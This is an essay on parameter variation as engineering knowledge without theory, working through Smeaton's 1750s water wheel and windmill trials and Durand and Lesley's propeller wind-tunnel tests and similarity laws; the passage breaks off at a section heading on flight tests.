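# Parameter variation: engineering knowledge without an underlying theory

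## What parameter variation is, and how Smeaton used it on water wheels

Parameter variation is a method engineers use to learn how a device performs when they cannot work it out beforehand. They repeatedly change a feature of the device, or a condition it runs under, and measure the result until they have a table or a chart. Millwrights, propeller designers, chemists and road builders have all worked this way, often with great success. However, the record does not explain why the device behaves as it does, which raises the question of whether it is enough to alter the device safely. For most of the method's history, this question concerned machines that a person had designed. It now also concerns circuits, neural networks and programs designed largely by an algorithm or an AI model, for which there may be no designer to ask.

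### Vincenti's account of the method

Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) wrote the standard analysis of parameter variation. According to Corn (2026), in *Walter G. Vincenti*, he joined the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aeronautical research body, in 1940 and worked on its first supersonic wind tunnels. In 1956 he accepted a chair at Stanford University, where he later turned to the history of technology. His 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, uses five episodes in American aviation between 1908 and 1953 to argue that engineers produce knowledge of their own and do not only apply what scientists discover.

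Part of the case for this is conceptual. Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, reports the argument that if technology were applied science by definition, nobody could account for the pyramids or the Roman roads, whose builders had no science to apply. This only establishes that some technology came before science. The rest of the case depends on historical examples in which twentieth-century engineers had plenty of physics available but still had to generate their own facts. All of these examples come from aeronautics, a limit that de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, regards as a reason to try Vincenti's categories on other industries. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, make a different criticism, that knowledge of methods fits none of Vincenti's six categories of engineering knowledge. The gap is odd, because parameter variation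 is itself a method and Vincenti devoted most of a chapter to it.

That chapter began as a 1979 article on the air-propeller tests of W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley. In it Vincenti defines parameter variation as repeatedly determining the performance of a material, process or device while systematically changing the parameters that define it or its operating conditions. With a water wheel, the number of paddles helps to define the wheel, while the load on the axle and the speed of the stream are operating conditions. The results form a *performance map*, which is a table, chart or fitted formula that a designer can use to look up the performance for given parameter values.

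According to Vincenti, engineers use parameter variation mainly to get round the lack of an *underlying theory*, meaning general principles from which they could calculate the performance of an untested design. A theory may exist but be too crude or too laborious to yield numbers that a designer would trust. Where a good theory is available, an engineer can vary the parameters on paper and calculate each result, so the method does not strictly require experiments. Vincenti also distinguishes the method from optimisation and the use of scale models, which often accompany it. Optimisation is the search for the best setting, and an engineer can map how a device performs without wanting the best version of it. Scale models save money, but someone then has to justify applying the results at full size.

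Engineers can use parameter variation alongside theory. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, described research engineers who use experiment and theory together to judge how well the theory will serve designers. John Smeaton, an English instrument maker, had done much the same in the 1750s with a water wheel two feet across.

### Smeaton's model wheel

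John Smeaton (1724–1792) trained as a maker of mathematical instruments. He described himself as a civil engineer, not a millwright, according to the Mills Archive's *John Smeaton F.R.S (1724-1792)* (2022). Water mills in his day used two main kinds of wheel. A stream turns an undershot wheel by pushing on its paddles, or floats, near the bottom. An overshot wheel has buckets that fill near the top and turn the wheel by their weight as they sink.

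The leading authorities disagreed about whether undershot or overshot wheels were better, and by how much. Bernard Forest de Bélidor, the author of a major French treatise on hydraulics, tried to prove that water did six times as much work on an undershot wheel as on an overshot one. John Theophilus Desaguliers, an English lecturer on experimental philosophy, reported from experience that a well-made overshot mill ground the same corn with a tenth of the water an undershot mill needed. In *An Experimental Examination of the Quantity and Proportion of Mechanic Power* (1776), Smeaton put the difference between the two estimates at 60 to 1.

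Smeaton began his own trials in 1751, ran most of them over the next two years, and held the results back until 1759 because he distrusted models and wanted to build real mills based on his conclusions first. In *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, he wrote that a model is "more apt to lead us from the truth than towards it" unless the experimenter accounts for how it differs from the full-sized machine.

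The model wheel measured 75 inches in circumference and stood in a narrow channel below a cistern. A hand pump returned the spent water to the cistern, and a cord winding on the axle lifted a pan of weights. Smeaton needed to know how fast the water was moving when it hit the wheel, how much water there was, and how much work the wheel did. He wanted to find all this "without having recourse to theory", because he did not trust the theories.

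The speed of the water was hard to measure because friction makes the rim of even an unloaded wheel move more slowly than the stream. Smeaton wound the cord the opposite way, so that the weights helped turn the wheel, and adjusted them until the wheel turned at the same rate with the water as without it. At that point the weights exactly cancelled the friction, and the rim was moving at the speed of the water. He measured the quantity of water with a pump that delivered the same volume at every stroke, counting the strokes per minute needed to keep the water level in the cistern constant. To calculate the work done per minute, he added an allowance for friction to the weight lifted and multiplied the total by the height the weight rose in that time.

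In the set of trials he wrote out in full, the water stood 30 inches deep in the cistern. With 4 pounds in the pan the wheel made 45 turns a minute. With 8 pounds it made 30, with 11 pounds 16½, and at 12 pounds it stopped. Load times turns gives 180, 240 and 181½, and none of the loads in between beat the 240, so 8 pounds was the best load for that flow. After the corrections for friction and for the weight of the pan, the wheel was lifting 9.375 pounds through 135 inches a minute. The stream supplied 264.7 pounds of water a minute, moving as fast as if it had fallen 15 inches. Smeaton called the work done the "effect" and the work available in the water the "power", and their ratio was

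$$\frac{9.375 \times 135}{264.7 \times 15} = \frac{1266}{3970} \approx 0.32$$

Smeaton used one piece of theory, the law of falling bodies, to convert the water's speed into a height of 15 inches, which he called the virtual head. This was half the actual depth because the water lost speed passing through the sluice.

Smeaton then repeated the experiment until he had 27 sets of trials, covering six sluice openings and water depths from 33 inches down to 6. In each set he looked for the load at which the wheel did the most work. The ratio of effect to power stayed between 0.28 and 0.32, and because it was highest where the power was greatest, he took it to be one-third for large works. The best speed for the rim was between a third and a half of the speed of the water, and he adopted two-fifths as the general rule.

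From the same table he drew four "maxims". For a given virtual head, the effect varies nearly as the quantity of water. For a given quantity, it varies nearly as the virtual head, and therefore as the square of the water's speed. For a given sluice opening, it varies nearly as the cube of the speed, because more water passes through when it flows faster. Desaguliers had taught that doubling the water's speed quadruples the work, but Smeaton's data for a given opening give eight times. The worst comparison misses by about an eighth, and Smeaton noticed that in nearly all the comparisons for the last three maxims, the weaker stream did slightly worse than predicted. He attributed this to friction he had not accounted for, which is plausible but may be worth checking.

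In a late trial, Smeaton cut the floats from 24 to 12, and the wheel did less work because more water slipped past between the floats and the floor. He then fitted a curved floor, long enough for each float to enter the curve before the one ahead had left it, and the wheel with 12 floats did almost as much work as it had with 24. So the effect of removing floats depended on the shape of the floor. Engineers and statisticians call this an *interaction*, and nobody can find one by changing a single feature and keeping everything else the same.

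For the overshot trials, Smeaton mounted a wheel of the same diameter with 36 buckets and ran 16 sets. Here he calculated the power from the water's whole descent, because someone would have to raise it that far to use it again. The effect was between 52% and 76% of the power, with two-thirds as the middle value, about double what the undershot wheel achieved. Most of the benefit came from the water's weight and very little from its impact on the buckets. When Smeaton raised the cistern to lengthen the total descent from 27 inches to 35, the extra fall added less than a seventh of its proportional share. He advised making the wheel as tall as the site allows and leaving only enough drop above it for the water to arrive slightly faster than the rim.

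Smeaton recommended running the overshot wheel at 30 turns a minute, a rim speed of about 3 feet a second, although it did the most work at about 20 turns and a twentieth less at 30. He chose the higher speed because a slower wheel needs bigger buckets and puts more strain on every part of the mill. From his measurements of work at different speeds, he could tell how much work he would lose by running the wheel faster. Those measurements did not cover strain, which he knew about from building mills.

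### Parent's theory and Smeaton's numbers

Smeaton's undershot results contradicted a theory that was about fifty years old. Antoine Parent, of the French Academy of Sciences, had calculated the best speed for an undershot wheel, and Desaguliers and the mathematician Colin Maclaurin had both adopted his answer. Parent assumed that the push of the water on a float varies as the square of their relative speed. If the water moves at speed $v$ and the float at $u$, the push is proportional to $(v-u)^2$ and the rate of work to $u(v-u)^2$, which is greatest when $u = v/3$. The push is then $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of what it would be on a float at rest, and the work is $4/9 \times 1/3 = 4/27$ of the power in the water, a little under 15 per cent.

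| | Parent, undershot | Smeaton, undershot | Smeaton, overshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best speed of the rim | 1/3 of the water's speed | 1/3 to 1/2 of the water's speed; 2/5 as a rule | about 3 feet a second |
| Work as a share of the water's power | 4/27, or 15% | 28 to 32%; a third in large works | 52 to 76%; two-thirds as the middle value |

Smeaton's wheel did about twice as much as Parent's theory allowed, at 28 to 32 per cent, when the water's power is calculated from the virtual head, which reflects the speed the water really had. Calculated from the full depth in the cistern, the set worked out above gives only 16 per cent, barely more than Parent's 4/27. All 27 sets in the table still exceed 4/27 on this basis, from just under 16 per cent with the narrowest opening and deepest water to just under 25 per cent with the widest opening. Smeaton used this second measure in 1776 when he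 wrote that some of his small trials did work equal to raising a quarter of the water back up. The virtual head is arguably the fairer basis, since Parent's theory concerned the blow of the water on the float, not losses at the sluice.

Smeaton could also explain why Parent's theory failed. Parent had pictured a wheel in an open river, where water that has struck a float can escape on all sides. Smeaton's model wheel, like most mill wheels, ran in a close-fitting channel, where the water can escape only by moving along with the float. The water piles up against the float, and Smeaton saw a sheet less than a quarter of an inch thick rise to press on the whole face of a float 3 inches high. In such a channel all the water has to slow from its own speed $v$ to the rim's speed $u$, so the push is proportional to $(v-u)$, not to its square. The work then varies as $u(v-u)$, which peaks when the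 rim moves at half the speed of the water, and the wheel then takes half the water's power. Smeaton gave the same limits in 1776 for an undershot wheel with no losses. By then he had directed the construction of a great many mills, and he reported that their output had always agreed with his calculations.

He gave no figures for those water mills, so readers can't check the agreement for themselves. The windmill part of the 1759 paper does include figures for a comparison. From trials on model sails 21 inches long, Smeaton calculated that 30-foot sails in an ordinary working wind should do the work of about 3⅔ horses. He then watched a mill of that size crushing rape seed. It drove the millstones at 7 turns a minute, while two horses on the same stones scarcely managed 3½. He had predicted a little over 1.8 times the work of two horses, and the mill did about twice their work in a wind slightly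 stronger than he had assumed. That is very good agreement for sails seventeen times as long as the models.

Parent was even further off on windmills. He had calculated that flat sails should stand at 55 degrees to the axle, but that angle did the least work of all the arrangements Smeaton tried. The angle that millers commonly used for flat sails, 72 to 75 degrees, did nearly 50% more. Parent's angle did let a sail bear the heaviest load for its area of cloth before it stopped, since the geometers had solved the problem for a stationary sail. Maclaurin had already seen the difference and had a formula that allowed for the sail's motion, but it needed a value for the speed of the sail relative to the wind, which the theory could not supply. Smeaton took that value from his own trials, but sails built to the formula did no better than flat ones until he turned them a few degrees further. He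 concluded that, because the resistance of the air was a matter of physics and not of geometry, "the true angle will best be assigned by experiment".

### Craftsman or scientist

In *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, Andrew Morris finds three aims in Smeaton's research on water wheels, windmills and mortars: to optimise a design, to test hypotheses, and to generate maxims. He disputes the view, held by most historians of technology in the 1990s, that Smeaton simply made the trial and error of the workshop systematic. On Morris's reading, Smeaton was also doing exploratory experimentation, varying things to find out what depends on what, and he tested other people's theories in the same series of trials.

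The 1759 paper supports Morris on most points. The search for the best load is optimisation, and the four maxims are generalisations that no miller needed in order to run a mill. Smeaton also sets out a clear hypothesis, that equal quantities of water falling equal distances should do equal work on any wheel. He says how conclusive the argument for it seems, then reports that the overshot wheel does twice as much. It is a little less clear that he was responding to Parent. In 1759 he named Parent only in connection with windmill sails, and on water wheels referred just to "theory". He did not present the whole programme as a response to Parent's errors until 1776, and by then he may have remembered it as better aimed than it was.

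The older view is also partly right. The millers had been right about flat sails and the mathematicians wrong, but generations of practice had missed an improvement to the Dutch type of sail, which millers already used. Smeaton found that turning it 7½ degrees from its customary position raised its work from 442 to 639 on his scale, an increase of about 45 percent.

One series of trials can serve several purposes at once. Zwart (2022), in *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*, sorted the experiments in more than 250 technical projects at Delft University of Technology into eight types. These include testing a hypothesis and determining the relationship between variables, which is how engineers fill in a performance map.

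### Which questions a map can answer

When Smeaton raised the load from the best value, 8 pounds, to 9 pounds, the wheel slowed from 30 turns a minute to 26½. Since he changed the load himself and left the water alone, his table supports the claim that the wheel would have turned more slowly in the 8-pound trial if the load had been 9 pounds. Philosophers call this relation *counterfactual dependence*. An outcome depends on a feature in this way if the outcome would have been different had the feature been different.

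The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have changed if someone had intervened on the factors it depends on. By that standard, a performance map already explains something, because it shows how performance would change with the parameters the engineer varied, at the tested values and, with some care, at values in between. It doesn't show the effect of changing a feature that stayed fixed in every test. A millwright can use Smeaton's table to predict the effect of a wider sluice, but not how the same wheel would perform in an open river, because Smeaton ran every trial in the channel. A reader who knows about the water piling up against the floats can say at least that the wheel would do worse. That is knowledge of a *mechanism*, the parts and processes inside a system that produce its behaviour. Woodward's view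 accommodates such knowledge, because it treats an explanation as deeper when it holds under a wider range of changes.

The channel also raises a problem for a stronger claim that Pitt builds on Vincenti's work, that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. Pitt argues that theories get overthrown, while a good handbook of calculations works anywhere as long as the user factors in the circumstances. Smeaton's one-in-three figure is as sound now as it was in 1759 for an undershot wheel in a close channel. But a user who did not know that the channel mattered would have no reason to factor it in, and would not find one in the columns of numbers. Smeaton gave the reason in the text beside them, and he knew to do so because he was arguing against a rival theory and had watched the water. It is harder to say whether a map without such notes is enough to make a change safely,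 and the answer probably varies with the device.

A map is still much more than a design that happens to work, and Vincenti's book contains a well-known example of such a design. In 1937 David Davis, an inventor with no formal training in engineering, persuaded the Consolidated Aircraft company to test a wing whose cross-section he had generated from his own formulas. The wing did so well in the wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology that Consolidated used it on the B-24 Liberator, a bomber that American factories built by the thousand. Davis had no aerodynamic theory that could explain the result. The likely reason, which became clear only later, is that the shape happened to keep the air flowing in smooth layers over an unusually large part of the surface, at least on a polished model.

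Consolidated did have some systematic data, since a tunnel test measures lift and drag at a series of angles to the wind. But the angle is a condition of operation, and the company lacked similar tests of neighbouring shapes, a little thicker or more curved. If a designer wanted a deeper wing to hold more fuel, or the factory could not keep to the exact contour, the success of the original did not show how much of the advantage would survive. Smeaton would have had the same problem if he had tried his wheel with 8 pounds in the pan, found that it ran well, and left out the other eight loads.

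## How Durand and Lesley mapped propeller performance

Consolidated had no tests of wings slightly different from the one it built. During the First World War, William F. Durand and Everett P. Lesley set out to run such tests on air propellers at Stanford, where Durand had come in 1904 to head mechanical engineering. According to Painter's *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (2023), the tests ran from 1916 to 1926 and covered 125 propellers, and the NACA contract was for $4,000. NACA Report 14, for 1917, covers the first 48 propellers, and Report 30, from 1919, extends those results.

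### What a propeller designer had to get right

A propeller blade is a narrow, twisted wing that travels in a circle as well as forwards. The engine turns it with a certain torque, or turning effort, and the blades pull the aircraft along with a certain thrust. Watts (1920), who had run propeller work for the British Admiralty and then the Air Ministry during the war, listed three tasks for the designer in *The Design of Screw Propellers*: making the propeller efficient, making it strong enough, and making its resistance balance the engine's torque at the speed where the engine worked best. The third was the hardest. If the propeller resists too much, the engine runs slow and loses power, and if it resists too little, the engine races.

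The resistance depends on both the aircraft's speed and how fast the propeller turns. So every pairing of engine and aircraft needed its own propeller, and the designer had to estimate the aircraft's speed before anyone had flown it. Shipbuilders managed by making small changes to propellers that had already worked. Watts wanted a more general method for aircraft, whose engines ranged from 30 to 800 horsepower and from 500 to 2,200 revolutions per minute.

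Two propeller theories were available. Corson, of NACA's Langley laboratory, traced the momentum theory to William Rankine in 1865 and the simple blade-element theory to William Froude in 1878, and saw no further major advance until about 1915.

The momentum theory replaces the propeller with a disc that speeds up the air passing through it. Suppose the aircraft flies at speed $V$ and the air goes through the disc at $V(1+a)$. The theory then puts the final speed of the wake at $V(1+2a)$. The thrust $T$ is the mass of air per second times the speed added to it, and the efficiency $\eta$ is the share of the work supplied that goes into moving the aircraft:

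$$T = \rho A V(1+a)\times 2aV, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air and $A$ is the area of the disc. A larger disc can produce the same thrust with a smaller $a$, so it wastes less energy. But the formulas don't include the number of blades, their width or their angle, so a designer can't use them to choose the shape of a real propeller.

The blade-element theory starts from the blades. Drzewiecki, in *Aerial Propellers*, cut each blade into short strips and treated every strip as a small wing. A strip at radius $r$ on a propeller making $N$ turns a second moves forward at $V$ and sideways at $2\pi rN$, so it follows a corkscrew path. Let $\beta$ be the angle between that path and the propeller's axis, so that $\tan\beta = 2\pi rN/V$, and let the drag on the strip be a fraction $\mu$ of its lift. The efficiency of the strip is then

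$$K = \frac{\tan\beta - \mu}{\tan\beta\,(1+\mu\tan\beta)}$$

With $\mu = 0.05$, the best strip, where $\beta$ is a little over 45 degrees, has an efficiency of 90.5 per cent, and the average for a whole blade is 85.5 per cent. These efficiencies depend heavily on $\mu$. Drzewiecki put the part of $\mu$ due to friction and blade thickness at 0.018, but he called this figure "a little arbitrary" and thought only laboratory tests could determine it. He also reported that his calculations had always agreed with practice. Watts was more guarded. He found the method surprisingly accurate when the designer combined it with a reasonable amount of experience, though it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the experience.

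The theories also led to opposite conclusions about something as basic as diameter. Drzewiecki's version left out the extra speed of the air that a propeller draws towards itself, and led Watts to the smallest practicable propeller. The momentum theory left out blade drag and led him to the largest. Watts favoured large propellers, and cited a trial in which an aircraft climbed better after its 2.9-metre propeller was replaced by a 3.41-metre one. But the smaller propeller had four blades and the larger had two, so the trial could not isolate the effect of diameter. Watts knew of no wind-tunnel experiments on the point, and noted that a proper comparison would need many models.

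### Forty-eight wooden models

In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand chose five features of a propeller and gave each two or three values. The most important is the pitch, the distance the propeller would advance in one turn if it were screwing through something solid. The pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
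| Mean width of blade | 15% or 20% of the radius |
| Outline of blade | nearly straight and parallel, or curved and tapering |
| Driving face of blade | flat or cambered (arched) |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform or varying |

Durand and Lesley made a model of every combination, $3\times2\times2\times2\times2 = 48$ in all, each with two blades and a diameter of 3 feet. If they had picked one starting design and changed one feature at a time, they would have needed only seven models. The other 41 let them look for interactions, such as the one Smeaton found between the number of floats on his wheel and the shape of the floor. For each feature with two values, the 48 models form 24 pairs that differ only in that feature. For example, a propeller absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power when its driving face was cambered, and the increase was larger on narrow blades than on wide ones.

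The wind tunnel was ready by early 1917. An 11-foot fan drew air through a tapering tube, across a closed room and out through a second tube. The stream in the room was 5.5 feet wide. Durand left for Washington that April, so Lesley supervised the experiments. The makers carved the model propellers by hand from sugar pine, using templates at six points along each blade.

Each observation required values for thrust, torque, turning speed, wind speed and air density. The propeller shaft could slide lengthwise, so the thrust pulled on a lever. The observer balanced this pull with weights on a scale beam, to about a hundredth of a pound. To measure torque, the observer used a coiled spring that joined two halves of the driving shaft and twisted under load. A disc on either side of the spring carried an electrical contact, and a telephone receiver clicked when both contacts passed their brushes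 at the same instant. Twisting the spring put the contacts out of step and silenced the click. The observer then moved one brush round until the click came back, and used the angle of the brush to find the torque.

A pencil recorded the propeller's turns on a revolving drum, timed against a seconds pendulum. The observers determined the wind speed from the drop in air pressure inside the room, which they checked every day against a Pitot tube, a standard instrument for measuring flow speed. They determined the air density from a barometer and wet- and dry-bulb thermometers.

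The air stream had edges, unlike the open sky, so Durand and Lesley narrowed it from its full 5.5 feet to see whether its width affected the results. The 3-foot propeller behaved the same at 5 feet, but its thrust and torque were about two and a half per cent higher at 4.5 feet, so the full stream was wide enough. In each test, the observers usually kept the fan speed constant and ran the model propeller at a series of speeds, taking 10 to 20 observations of about a minute each (Durand and Lesley, 1919, *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*).

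### Why one curve serves many sizes and speeds

Twenty minutes of readings on a 3-foot model would be of little use if they applied only to 3-foot propellers in a 40-mile-an-hour wind. To get more out of them, suppose that for a given shape of propeller the thrust $T$ depends only on the air density $\rho$, the diameter $D$, the forward speed $V$ and the turns per second $N$. The product $\rho V^2D^2$ has the units of a force, so dividing the thrust by it leaves a pure number. The only other pure number that these quantities can form, apart from combinations of the two, is $V/ND$. Whatever the law of propellers may be, it must then take the form

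$$T_c = \frac{T}{\rho V^2D^2} = f\!\left(\frac{V}{ND}\right)$$

The same reasoning applies to the torque $Q$, which is a force times a length and so needs one more power of the diameter:

$$Q_c = \frac{Q}{\rho V^2D^3} = h\!\left(\frac{V}{ND}\right)$$

The ratio $V/ND$ matters because it fixes the angle at which the air meets each part of the blade. The propeller advances a distance $V/N$ in one turn, and $V/ND$ is that distance measured in diameters. At the tip, the air arrives at an angle to the plane of rotation whose tangent is $V/(\pi ND)$, ignoring any motion the propeller itself gives the air. Two propellers of the same shape and the same $V/ND$ therefore meet the air at the same angles all along their blades, and if the forces are proportional to density, area and the square of the speed, their coefficients are equal.

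Efficiency needs no separate measurement. The useful power is thrust times forward speed, and the power absorbed is $2\pi NQ$, so

$$\eta = \frac{TV}{2\pi NQ} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{T_c}{Q_c}\,\frac{V}{ND}$$

Three curves, showing thrust, torque and efficiency against $V/ND$, thus describe one shape of propeller. Without this step, an engineer would have to vary density, diameter, speed and rotation rate separately, and ten values of each would require 10,000 readings per shape.

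Durand worked through an example. A propeller of the same shape as model 1 is 8 feet across and turns at 1,200 revolutions a minute, on an aircraft flying at 72 miles an hour at 3,000 feet. In feet and seconds, $N$ is 20 and $V$ is 105.6, so

$$\frac{V}{ND} = \frac{105.6}{20\times 8} = 0.66$$

At 0.66 the charts for model 1 give 0.685 for thrust and 0.970 for torque. Durand had multiplied the thrust coefficient by 100 and the torque coefficient by 1,000 to get convenient numbers. He also measured force in pounds and density in pounds per cubic foot, so the charted values include a constant for gravity and work only in those units. Air at 3,000 feet weighs about 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, and the rest is arithmetic:

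$$T = \frac{0.685}{100}\times0.071\times105.6^2\times8^2 \approx 347\ \text{pounds}$$

$$Q = \frac{0.970}{1000}\times0.071\times105.6^2\times8^3 \approx 393\ \text{pound-feet}$$

$$\eta = \frac{347\times105.6}{2\pi\times20\times393} \approx 0.74$$

The propeller absorbs just under 90 horsepower and turns about 67 horsepower of that into useful work. The same point on the chart describes the 3-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind, turning at about 1,780 revolutions a minute and producing about 16 pounds of thrust.

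For comparison, momentum theory gives $a \approx 0.125$ and an efficiency of 89 per cent for an 8-foot disc producing 347 pounds of thrust. That efficiency is a true upper limit but a poor estimate, since the actual efficiency is 15 percentage points lower, partly because of blade drag. A designer who relied on the theory would expect nearly 80 useful horsepower from the engine and get 67.

### Reading off a change of pitch

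Models 1, 5 and 9 have narrow, straight-sided, flat-faced blades of uniform pitch, and differ only in pitch ratio. Durand and Lesley gave these efficiencies for them:

| $V/ND$ | Pitch ratio 0.5 (model 9) | Pitch ratio 0.7 (model 5) | Pitch ratio 0.9 (model 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.668 | 0.620 | 0.590 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.670 |
| 0.65 | 0.470 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 0.80 | no figure | 0.666 | 0.786 |

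The propeller in Durand's example works close to the third row. Reducing its pitch ratio from 0.9 to 0.7 would lose no efficiency there, and would gain a little in a climb, when the aircraft moves more slowly and $V/ND$ falls. Reducing it to 0.5 would greatly reduce efficiency in level flight. If the designer expects a faster aircraft, with $V/ND$ near 0.8, the higher pitch ratio is much more efficient. No pitch ratio is best in all conditions, but the designer can use the table to compare the efficiency of each choice.

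At $V/ND = 0.65$, model 9 still produces thrust even though it advances 0.65 of a diameter in each turn, which is further than its nominal pitch. This is possible because the nominal pitch refers to the flat driving face of the blade, and the rounded back also produces lift. Model 5, with a nominal pitch of 25.2 inches, produced thrust until it was advancing 34.5 inches a turn. A designer who treated the propeller literally as a screw would miss this effect, but the measured curves include it.

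Pitch affects power as well as efficiency, and a propeller with a lower pitch absorbs less power. With the aircraft standing still and the same tip speed, model 1 took nearly twice the power of model 9. Model 9 gave almost 50 percent more thrust per unit of power, which helps considerably at takeoff. In the example, a designer who cut the pitch ratio to 0.7 and changed nothing else would therefore find the engine running too fast.

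A different diameter could restore the balance, but changing the diameter also changes $V/ND$. Durand therefore drew a second set of charts, following a pattern devised by Gustave Eiffel, that plotted the logarithm of $P/\rho N^3D^5$, where $P$ is the power absorbed, against the logarithm of $V/ND$. If the designer knows the power, speed, turns and air density but not the diameter, each guess at the diameter gives a point on the chart. These points lie on a straight line of slope 5, because one expression contains $D^5$ and the other $D$. The line crosses the curve for a given shape of propeller at the diameter that suits the engine. With the scales Durand printed along the edges, a designer could find this diameter using a ruler and a pair of dividers.

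The grid had no pitch ratio of 0.8, so a designer who wanted one had to interpolate. That seems fairly safe between 0.7 and 0.9, where the curves shift steadily. Interpolating was riskier for the shape of the driving face, because the grid had only two shapes and one in between might have performed better than both.

### Repeating and extending the grid

Durand and Lesley tested that case in 1918, with Lesley again in charge, using blades with half the original camber. These blades were less efficient than the flat ones but more efficient than the fully cambered ones, so any camber that improved on a flat face would have to be smaller still. The 16 new models also added six blade outlines and a pitch ratio of 1.1, which raised the maximum efficiency again. On another model, they could turn the blades in the hub and clamp them at eight angles. Its maximum efficiency rose until the mean pitch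 ratio reached about 1.04.

Durand and Lesley also tested propellers outside the original operating conditions. They ran pairs of propellers one behind the other, braked 12 models so that they resisted the wind, and measured 67 models in still air. The still-air tests needed different coefficients because, with no forward speed, $\rho V^2D^2$ is zero and $T_c$ is undefined. They divided the thrust by $\rho N^2D^4$ instead.

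The report's most useful part may be its correction of the earlier results. In 1917 the observers measured the friction in the apparatus before and after each test and assumed it held steady in between. Lesley found that it drifted, and retested all the original propellers, taking a friction reading with each observation. For model 1 near its best efficiency, the error was 0.11 foot-pounds in a torque of 4.38, and correcting it raised the efficiency from 0.765 to 0.785. The efficiency in the worked example rises from 74 per cent to between 75 and 76.

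An error of that size hardly matters to someone choosing between pitch ratios of 0.5 and 0.7, but it reversed one of the five comparisons in the grid. Durand had found that propellers with a pitch varying along the blade were generally slightly less efficient than those with uniform pitch, but after the correction they were generally slightly more efficient. Model 17, the varying-pitch version of model 5, now reached an efficiency of 0.770, against 0.752 for model 5. All 24 pairs had the same kind of measuring error, so making many comparisons had not prevented the wrong conclusion.

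### How much theory the map contained

Durand and Lesley used some theory, even though Vincenti presents these tests as a way around the lack of a usable one. The tests did let the designer in the example get a thrust and an efficiency without calculating the flow of air over a blade.

The varying pitch came from Drzewiecki, who held that every strip of a blade should meet the air at the same small angle. Durand shaped half of his models on that rule, with an angle of 3 degrees. Drzewiecki recommended 3 degrees for water but 1 degree 50 minutes for air, so the models did not quite match his own design for aircraft. Durand acknowledged that another angle might work better. He also used Drzewiecki's system to design the large fan that drove the wind tunnel.

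The coefficients contain more theory than this, and that theory matters more because every prediction for a full-sized propeller depends on it. They rest on a *similarity law*, a rule for when results from a model of one size hold for an object of another size. Sterrett explains in *Scale Modeling* that this kind of reasoning requires only a list of the quantities that matter, not the equation governing the device. It therefore suits engineers who lack a theory. But the list is still a claim about physics, and the results may mislead if it omits an important quantity.

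Durand knew this, and the last part of his report is an unusually frank account of what he left out. He listed some fifteen things that might affect a propeller, including the viscosity of the air, the speed of sound, and the stiffness and density of the blade. If the shape, the finish of the surface and the turbulence of the air are alike, the model and the full-sized propeller still have to agree on five ratios:

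- $V/ND$
- the viscosity of the air, divided by $\rho DV$
- the speed of sound, divided by $V$
- the stiffness of the blade material, divided by its density times $V^2$
- the density of the blade, divided by that of the air

In ordinary air these conditions conflict. To match the viscosity ratio of the 8-foot propeller at 72 miles an hour, a 3-foot model would need a wind of 192 miles an hour, but most of the runs were at 30 or 40. At that higher speed, the model would no longer match the ratio involving the speed of sound. Only a full-sized copy satisfies all five conditions. Sterrett describes the same difficulty as a general limit on scale models, and says modellers settle for approximate similarity and try to keep the resulting errors from affecting the behaviour they care about.

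Durand settled for $V/ND$ alone. He argued that the flow around a propeller is so turbulent that viscosity can hardly matter. He also argued that experiments showed compressibility and blade bending had little effect in many cases. He did not claim to have proved any of this, and held that the justification had to come from experience.

Durand and Lesley had already built copies of model 7 at 30, 42 and 48 inches to compare with the 36-inch original. The coefficients nearly agreed at equal $V/ND$, though those of the 36-inch model were slightly high, which Durand attributed to a small difference in shape. This is good evidence for the law over the sizes they tried, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the smallest, and an 8-foot propeller is twice the size of the largest.

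In the standing tests, Durand and Lesley found that at the heaviest loads, about 30 kilograms, a blade tip could bend by 1.5 centimetres and change its angle by 2 degrees. In the worked example, the driving face at the tip is only about 4 degrees from the oncoming air, so 2 degrees would be a serious change of shape. The matching load on the model in that example was only about a quarter as large, so the blade presumably bent much less. Even so, stiffness was an *omitted parameter*, a feature that affects the outcome but that the experimenters did not vary, so the charts could not be used to find the effect of building the same shape in a different material. Durand had planned from the start to compare the models with full-sized propellers in flight, which could show whether such omissions mattered.

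The missing theory was a theory of the functions $f$ and $h$. Dimensional reasoning shows that $T_c$ depends on $V/ND$ for a given shape, but not what the curve looks like or how it moves when the blade gets wider. Durand said that no algebra could determine the unknown function, though an experiment could find its value in any particular case. To calculate the curves from the shape of a blade, an engineer would have needed the lift and drag of each section on a rotating blade, and the speed and direction that the propeller gives to the air before the blades meet it. Drzewiecki's theory left out this effect on the incoming air, and the momentum theory supplied only an average of it over the whole disc.

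De Bothezat (1919) published a general theory, *The General Theory of Blade Screws*, in the same NACA annual volume as the second set of propeller tests. But a later NACA report, *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, still described the corrections for angle of attack, blade proportions, speed and interference as uncertain. In *Propeller design I*, Weick (1926) set out the blade-element method that the US Navy used, with lift and drag figures taken from tests of model propellers rather than model wings.

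## How the propeller data held up in flight, against theory and at high tip speeds

Durand had assumed that a propeller and its model behave alike at the same $V/ND$, and he thought that only experience could justify this. In the summer of 1924, Lesley finally ran the flight tests Durand had planned. He tested five wooden propellers, each 8 feet 2 inches across, on a Vought VE-7 biplane at NACA's Langley laboratory, and Durand tested 3-foot copies at Stanford. The five had pitch ratios of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and blades of three different widths. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found close agreement in efficiency, but the full-sized propellers' thrust and power absorption were both 6 to 10 per cent higher than expected from the model tests.

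### Working out thrust and power in the air

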